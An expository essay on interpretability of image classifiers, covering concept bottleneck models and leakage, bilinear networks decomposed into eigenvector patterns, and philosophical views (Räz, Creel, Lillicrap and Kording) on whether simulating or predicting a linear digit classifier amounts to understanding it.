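A concept bottleneck model avoids unlabelled patches by using concepts that people have already named. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one for the same 200 bird species. A deep network scores the photograph on 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape. A linear classifier then chooses the species from those scores alone.

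The inputs to the second step are meaningful in both of the senses that matter for decomposability. A birdwatcher knows what "black wings" means and which species tend to have them. But the linear classifier isn't especially short. It needs 112 multiplications for one species, which would take a person about 19 minutes by hand, and 22,400 for all of them, which would take 62 hours. The total is nearly three times what the linear classifier for handwritten digits needs.

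Concepts help most with counterfactual questions. A reader can change an attribute from "yes" to "no", recalculate the last step and see exactly what the model would have output. Koh and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who notices that the model has labelled a flaw in the X-ray as a bone spur. She can correct that one value, and in their tests such corrections made the predictions considerably more accurate. They stress that the edit changes a value inside the model, not the patient's knee. Likewise, changing a stored number in a linear pixel classifier may have a different effect from changing the scene.

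The opaque step now lies between the pixels and the attributes, but people can check an attribute more easily than a similarity score. They can look at the photograph to see whether the wings are black, for example. Koh and colleagues report that the models got 3.1 to 3.4 percent of the bird attributes wrong, or about three or four of the 112 in a typical photograph.

This figure is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers gave every image of a species the same attributes. The original labels were noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings, even in a photograph that hid them. A network could therefore get all 112 attributes right by recognising the species and then listing its standard attributes. The attributes would look like the reasons for the network's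 answer, even though the network had derived them from that answer. The knee X-rays avoid this problem because each image has its own labels, but the second step there is a small neural network instead of a linear classifier.

A model can also pass extra information through the attributes, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a digit classifier has a concept called "closed loop", which is true of both 6 and 9. The deep network might give this concept a value of 0.90 for every 6 and 0.95 for every 9. Both values mean "yes". But the next layer can compute

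100 × value − 92.5

which is −2.5 for a 6 and 2.5 for a 9. The classifier then separates the two digits using a concept that they share. A reader who looked only at the named concept would wrongly conclude that having a loop favours a 9. Measuring how often the concepts are right wouldn't reveal the problem, since every answer about the loop is correct.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how researchers edit a concept in practice. They replace its internal value with the 5th percentile of the values seen in the data for "no", or the 95th for "yes". The value is therefore continuous, and many different numbers can stand for the same answer.

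How much a model can leak depends on how it was trained. Koh and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, the species classifier learns from the true attributes, which are always 0 or 1, so it cannot learn a trick like the one with the loop. In the second, it learns from the finished network's scores. In the third, both parts learn together, and the network can adjust its scores to make the species easier to predict. The error rates on birds were 24.0, 24.3 and 19.9 percent, respectively, compared with 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

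The third method's advantage may come partly from leakage, but these results aren't enough to prove it. Training both parts together might also help the network detect the most useful attributes. Leakage could have occurred in the second method too, yet it did no better than the first. Someone who wants the attributes to carry only the information their names describe has a reason to choose the first method, though it was about four percentage points less accurate than the third here.

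According to Kim and colleagues, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the concepts learned by concept bottleneck models failed to correspond to real-world ones. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites that work and two further studies of leakage, one of them from 2025, and credits Havasi and colleagues with a remedy. The attributes may still be useful, but a reader can't assume that a weight on "black wings" measures the effect of black wings alone.

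### Breaking a network into whole-image patterns

Both of these approaches put a deep network between the pixels and the part that people read. A third approach leaves the whole calculation open to inspection and changes the arithmetic so that people can read more of it. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study networks that only compute weighted sums and multiply pairs of them. Most neural networks apply a step such as replacing negative sums with zero, which makes it hard to trace how the weights affect the output.

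The product of two weighted sums of pixels is a weighted sum over pairs of pixels. In a network with one such layer, the score for each digit is therefore

score = Σ qᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs and qᵢⱼ is the weight for pixels i and j together. With 784 pixels there are 307,720 different pairs (counting each pixel paired with itself), and nobody could read that many weights. But a standard technique called eigendecomposition rewrites the same score as

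score = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a list of 784 numbers, so software can display it as a picture, much like a linear classifier's template. Each λ determines how strongly that picture counts and whether it raises or lowers the score.

A case with two pixels shows how this works. If the score is simply x₁x₂, it can be rewritten as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For pixel values of 3 and 1, the left side is 3 and the right side is 4 − 1 = 3. The first pattern responds when both pixels have ink, and the second lowers the score when they differ.

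The rewriting reproduces the model exactly. Pearce and colleagues' digit networks have up to a few hundred patterns for each digit, but most of these have almost no effect. In the earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept only the ten most important patterns for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The shortened model consists of 100 pictures, compared with ten for a linear classifier.

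The classifier gains decomposability but not simulatability. Just comparing its 100 patterns with an image by hand would take 78,400 multiplications, or about nine days without a break. Training also isn't guaranteed to have a single solution, unlike training a linear model with an L2 penalty. In practice, though, the most important pattern for a digit was much the same across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 means identical apart from scale.

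Many of the patterns are easy to describe. For the digit 5, the first two that raise the score detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. One that lowers the score responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. The strongest pattern against a 4 detects the part that would turn it into a 9. A linear classifier has to combine all this evidence in one template for each digit, whereas this network can keep separate patterns for different strokes.

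Because the formula squares v·x, ink on the positive (blue) part has the same effect as ink on the negative (red) part. Ink that adds up to 6 on blue alone gives a square of 36, and so does ink that adds up to −6 on red alone. If both are present, they cancel out and the result is 0. A reader who took blue as evidence for the digit and red as evidence against it would therefore be wrong. Pearce and colleagues found a pattern for the digit 1 in which blue and red seem to show 1s with different slants.

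A reader can't always understand one pattern without looking at the others. The three images that drew the largest response from the strongest pattern in favour of a 1 were all 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect that another pattern cancels this out by responding to horizontal lines in the middle of the image and lowering the score for a 1. Suppressor pixels cause a similar problem in a linear template.

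The pictures also depend on how the network was trained. At first, the patterns were noisy and had large values near the edges of the image, where digits almost never have ink. Adding random noise during training removed the edge values, and a penalty on large weights cleaned up the rest. The two changes together left the network's accuracy unchanged. This fits Rudin's general argument that when many models are about equally accurate on the same data, at least one of them is probably easy to understand.

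Two experiments suggest that the patterns reveal something true about the network. The first used a puzzle in which the solver has to discover the secret rule a network uses to label MNIST digits "true" or "false". Other researchers had solved it with a combination of methods, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and looked only at its weights. The dominant pattern showed a particular handwritten 1. The rule was to answer "true" if the image closely resembled either that 1 or its negative, and squaring the match gives both a high score.

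The second experiment used the patterns to find a weakness in a network trained without noise. The network had learned to rely on pixels at the outer edge that contain ink in fewer than 1 percent of the images. A mask that changed only those pixels, built without running the network, caused more errors than a scrambled version of the same mask. Most people would read the altered digits as before, so they could not have foreseen these errors from the digits alone. Here, reading the weights led to a correct prediction of the network's behavior.

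Specialists achieved these successes on small networks. Pearce and colleagues did not test whether other people see the same strokes in the patterns or can use the patterns to predict an output. They concede that their explanations, though fully grounded in the weights, are generally harder for people to follow than those from other methods. They also can't guarantee that each pattern has a single meaning. Each added layer breaks every pattern down into a further set of patterns, so the number grows exponentially and there are soon too many for anyone to look through.

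## Is recomputing or predicting a classifier the same as understanding it?

People can run a classifier by hand, or predict its output, and still seem not to understand it. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what is missing. Their views are easier to compare using one example, a linear classifier that decides whether a handwritten digit is a 3 or an 8. It has 784 weights w and a bias b, and for an image x it outputs 3 if the score w·x + b is positive and 8 if it is negative.

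A person can simulate a classifier perfectly by hand without learning anything about how it tells a 3 from an 8. For example, a clerk might receive two printed lists of 784 numbers, with instructions to multiply them in pairs, add up the products and the bias, and write "A" if the total is positive and "B" if it is negative. At ten seconds a product, the job would take 2 hours and 11 minutes. The clerk could do it without a mistake and not know that one of the lists came from an image or that A stands for 3. If someone shuffled both lists in the same way, the clerk would do the same work without noticing.

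Suppose an observer has spent ten years beside a sorting machine that contains the classifier. She has never seen the weights and doesn't know whether the machine adds numbers or applies a series of yes-or-no tests. But she predicts its output correctly 99 percent of the time, and she foresees many of its errors because she has noticed that it classifies 3s with tightly curled ends as 8s. She would get nearly full marks on tests of forward prediction. *ConSim* (2025), for example, scores a person or a language model only on how many new outputs they guess correctly.

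*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), a paper about AI systems, adopts the view from recent philosophy that understanding means seeing why things are as they are. By that standard, neither the clerk nor the observer understands the classifier. The clerk knows that the total was positive and the observer knows that a curled 3 will come out as an 8, but neither knows why. On the paper's account, someone who understands something should also be able to tell where their patterns apply and where they fail. The observer learned her patterns from ordinary handwriting. If someone altered the images slightly to fool the classifier, she would probably predict most of its outputs incorrectly, and she couldn't tell from her experience that her patterns had failed.

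### Grasping the function as a whole

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks what people understand when they understand a linear model or a small decision tree. His answer is about the function the trained model computes, meaning the relation between its inputs and outputs. He leaves aside how training produced the model and whether the model is right about the world. In a 2022 preprint of the paper, he wrote that the aim is to understand this relation and not the computations. If that is the aim, working through the computations for two hours, as the clerk did, is not the same as understanding the model.

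Räz says that people understand a function to the extent that they grasp it, and that grasping must be something they can teach and check, not just a feeling. He borrows one criterion from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who look at whether a person can reason about a model, manipulate it and work out what would happen if something changed. He borrows another from De Regt and Dieks, who look at whether the person can anticipate roughly how it will behave without calculating.

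Räz finds both criteria useful, but the clerk arguably satisfies only the first. If someone asks what happens when number 406 on the first list goes up by 50, the clerk can look up the weight, multiply, and have the exact answer in ten seconds. With a linear model, such questions are so easy to answer by calculation that a correct answer is little evidence of understanding.

The observer does better on the second criterion, because she anticipates the classifier's behaviour without calculating anything. Räz could accept this without saying that she fully understands the classifier, since he considers knowing what a model does necessary but not sufficient for full understanding. He is also interested in the whole function, which covers every possible image, while she knows it only for the kinds of handwriting she has seen.

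### What additivity tells a person

Räz gives four reasons why people can grasp linear models. The function has a simple shape, a straight line for one input and a flat plane for two. Each weight shows how strongly its input counts in the calculation. The model is additive, so the inputs do not interact. The same change to an input always has the same effect on the output, whatever the inputs' starting values.

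A person who knows these properties can draw useful conclusions without seeing any weights. Suppose that closing the left side of one 3 lowers its score by 6. Adding the same ink to any other image where those pixels are blank will also lower its score by 6, whether the image shows an 8, a 5 or a cat. The observer has no reason to expect this, because she doesn't know that the machine adds.

Additivity also settles what the classifier does with a blend of two images. If a program averages two images pixel by pixel, the blend's score is the average of the two scores:

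w·(x + x′)/2 + b = ½(w·x + b) + ½(w·x′ + b)

Two images of a 3 with scores of 2 and 6 therefore produce a blend with a score of 4. If the classifier labels both images 3, it must also label the blend 3, even if the blend looks like a tangle of lines. A decision tree may label the blend differently, because the two original images may reach different leaves and the blend may reach another one.

A person who can see a linear model's scores needs only 785 test images to work out the whole model. A blank image gives the bias, and 784 images, each with ink at a different pixel, give the weights. The score of any possible image can then be calculated by addition. Räz describes this as inferring a model's global behaviour from its local behaviour, and notes that it doesn't work for trees. A tree's behaviour on one kind of image gives no information about its behaviour on other kinds.

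Räz thinks that people grasp trees differently, starting from the top. A tree divides all possible inputs into regions and gives the same output throughout each one. A reader first has to grasp the division and then learn which output belongs to each region. A drawing of the tree helps because it describes each region simply, by the answers on the path that leads to it. A small tree can be easy to grasp even if it has thousands of inputs, since the reader can ignore those it never tests. A large tree can be harder to grasp, because a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite dataset and become as complicated as the data.

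Räz studied only models that output a number and left classification for later work. His third and fourth reasons are true of a linear classifier's score but not of its label. Suppose an image has a score of −5 and two extra spots of ink would each add 3 to the score. Either spot alone brings the score to −2, which leaves the label at 8, but both together bring it to 1, which changes the label to 3. The pixels don't interact in the score, but whether one of them changes the label depends on the others. A pixel's effect on the probability also depends on the others. In logistic regression, raising the score from 0 to 1 increases the probability of a 3 from 50 to 73 percent, while raising the score from 4 to 5 increases it only from 98.2 to 99.3 percent.

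### Degrees of understanding

Räz holds that understanding comes in degrees. It generally declines as a model gets more inputs, as it becomes larger, as the effect of each input becomes less regular, and as more inputs interact in complicated ways. The digit classifier's 784 inputs and as many weights make it harder to understand, but each input has a completely regular effect on its score, and the inputs don't interact in producing that score. Deep networks do badly on all four counts. A small pixel tree uses few inputs, but they interact along each path.

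Räz doesn't combine these into one measure, and he doubts that anyone can do so consistently. His example is MARS, a method with features of both linear models and trees. It chooses the final model with a formula that penalises extra variables and extra splits, but no theory determines how heavily each should count. We therefore can't use his account to decide whether a person understands the 784-weight classifier better than a tree with 50 questions.

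It also leaves out whether people can read the template as a picture. The four reasons apply equally to a classifier trained on shuffled pixels, which has just as many inputs but whose template looks like static. A person can anticipate much less about that classifier without calculating. Räz's account has room for this difference, because he thinks people grasp a model first through its form and then through pictures of its parts. In a generalized additive model, which adds up curves instead of weighted inputs, they look at a separate graph for each input. A linear pixel classifier would need 784 graphs, each showing a straight line. The template shows all their slopes in one picture, but people must be able to read that picture for the second step to work.

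### Knowing the kind of model and knowing the model

Everything that follows from additivity alone is true of all linear classifiers. If someone reversed the sign of every weight and of the bias, the new classifier would output 8 wherever the old one output 3, and 3 wherever the old one output 8. A person who knew only that the classifier was additive could not tell which of the two they had. Creel (2020) makes the same point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* about programs that computers develop by repeated mutation and selection. She notes that people may know what class of algorithms such a program belongs to without knowing the algorithm itself.

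Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the program on particular data. She argues that each can exist without the others.

The digit classifier is structurally transparent to anyone who can read a few lines of code that multiply and add. It also has a good deal of run transparency, because a program can print the pixel values and all 784 products for an image. That record can reveal faults that nobody could find in the weights. Suppose the designers trained the classifier on pixel values between 0 and 1, but the machine gives it values between 0 and 255. For one image, the weighted sum should be −1. Adding the bias of 3 should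 give a score of 2, so the classifier should output the digit 3. The machine instead computes −255 + 3 = −252 and outputs the digit 8.

Creel also counts knowledge of the training data towards run transparency, but pixel-level transparency doesn't include that knowledge. In one of her examples, Google researchers generated pictures of the features a network used to identify dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. The researchers suspected that none of the training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Similarly, a reader of the digit classifier can't recognise suppressor pixels without the training images.

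Whether the classifier is functionally transparent depends on what counts as its algorithm. If the algorithm is "multiply each pixel by its weight, add up the results and compare the total with zero", then this and every other linear classifier is functionally transparent. Creel describes the perceptron, an early model that did this with inputs of 0 or 1, as simple and notes that mathematicians have proved guarantees about its performance.

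But Creel says that larger neural networks lack functional transparency even when someone can trace every step, because an observer still can't tell why a network classified an image successfully or how much each part contributed. In the linear classifier, each pixel's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. An observer still can't tell why the classification succeeds, because knowing that 784 products add up to 4 doesn't explain why such a total separates 3s from 8s. If only a rule such as "check whether the left side is closed" counts as the algorithm, the classifier can have structural and run transparency without functional transparency. Creel doesn't discuss linear classifiers of digit images, so this extends her argument beyond her own examples.

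She also objects to Lipton's simulatability. She argues that following one input to its output is not enough, because a model might have one easy path, such as one that ends immediately in an error message. This is a good objection for decision trees, but a clerk who has processed one image with the linear classifier has used every weight, so the clerk's failure to understand it can't come from having seen too little of the model.

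### Complete records without understanding

Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticise the way people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue against this for image classifiers, without running an experiment. They point out that researchers have every weight of a trained network and can test it however they like, yet nobody they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. Researchers do understand the code that trains the network, which fits on a few pages.

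Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least so far, people need a compact description to understand a system. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules like this for Go, and any such list would leave out much that matters.

A linear classifier with 785 parameters is much more compact than networks trained on ImageNet, which researchers reportedly can't readily compress to fewer than about 100,000 parameters. But 785 numbers are still far more than three rules.

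Some linear systems have much shorter descriptions than their size suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 units whose activity stays within six dimensions because of the structure of its connections. In the digit classifier, only one of the 784 independent ways an image can change affects the score. For example, if two pixels have weights of 0.03 and 0.06, raising the first by 20 and lowering the second by 10 changes the score by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But specifying the one kind of change that affects the score takes all 784 weights.

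An approximate description might be shorter. Lillicrap and Kording point out that physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are all alike, but they doubt that this will work for brains, where each cell may be unique. Neighbouring pixels in handwritten digits are nearly interchangeable, so digit templates may be more like the gas. To test this, someone could replace the weights in each block of 4 by 4 pixels with their average, which leaves 49 numbers, and count how often the classifier's output changes. If it rarely changed, "ink in the gap on the left counts towards an 8" might be a good summary of many weights. Frequent changes would mean that the classifier depends on details that people overlook when they see a shape in the template.

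Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how training produces a network instead of trying to interpret the trained network. This approach suits linear models with an L2 penalty especially well, because their training has only one solution. Someone who knows the training procedure can also build a better classifier or adapt the existing one to new digits, which the clerk can't do. That person still can't hold thousands of training images in mind, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may understand how training turns data into weights without grasping the data.

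### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete data leads to understanding. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. It has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand it well. They recorded every transistor while the chip started up three video games, then analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

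One method was to disable the transistors one at a time and see whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 affected none. Another 186 each stopped exactly one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game, though a researcher might have concluded from this test that some were. Other transistors switched more or less often depending on the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it.

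Other methods found some real features, including the chip's clock signal, but none revealed how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, because engineering students do learn how such a chip works. They learn it in terms of larger units, such as registers that store numbers and circuits that add them, and the analyses did not find this organisation.

Some of these methods would work much better on a linear classifier. Disabling a pixel removes its product from the score and changes nothing else, so disabling each of the 784 pixels in turn, on an image with ink everywhere, would reveal all the weights. These experiments would fail if the experimenter recorded only the label, as Jonas and Kording recorded only whether the game started. If the score is 4 and no product is larger than 0.05, disabling any one pixel leaves the label unchanged, so the experimenter would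 conclude that no pixel matters.

The transistors' link with brightness was misleading because it didn't reveal their roles, and this problem carries over more directly to image classifiers. Measuring how each pixel varies with the output doesn't reveal the weights, because of suppressor pixels and interchangeable neighbouring pixels.

The chip's designers gave it an organisation that engineers could describe, but the neuroscience methods failed to find it. Nobody designed the classifier's weights, and they all feed into a single sum, so the classifier may have no hidden organisation to find. The experiment is good evidence that complete records aren't enough to understand a complicated system, but weaker evidence that people can't understand a linear one.

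### Whether understanding is the right demand

Some philosophers doubt that people should demand interpretability at all. Räz reports that Krishnan, in the 2020 article *Against Interpretability*, finds the term unclear and questions whether it names an important problem in its own right. Räz agrees that people understand different models in different ways, but still thinks interpretability is a worthwhile goal. He points out that mathematicians prove theorems by many methods and can still check whether a particular proof is acceptable.

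His reply answers the doubt about clarity better than the doubt about importance. A post office that wants fewer misdirected letters can measure the classifier's error rate on new letters. If it wants a guarantee that small changes to an image won't alter the output, it can use a program to compute one. Neither requires anyone to understand the weights. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research similarly argues, about much larger models, that explanations may never catch up with models' growing complexity, but that this is less of a problem than it seems because a model can be useful even when its explanation is wrong.

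Creel argues that scientists, programmers and the public are all right to want transparency, partly because it helps them find unintended behaviour. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep only about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. Some of them object to using a neural network to select those collisions if they can't check why it selects them.

Yet one of Creel's own examples suggests that people can detect faults in a program without first understanding it. Cosmologists ran the same model in two standard software packages, and the different results revealed coding errors that nobody had noticed. To fix the errors and bring the packages into full agreement, however, they needed to know how the programs worked and had to check details such as the accuracy of the numerical integration.

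The same approach could work for the digit classifier. Comparing it with a second classifier would reveal some of its errors, though not errors both had learned from the same flawed images. The observer could suggest handwriting that the classifier is likely to misread. If the classifier had learned to recognise 3s by a dark margin left by a scanner, the clerk's worksheet would show exactly how much the margin added to each score. But someone would have to know which of the 784 products came from the margin, and that a margin has nothing to do with being a 3.
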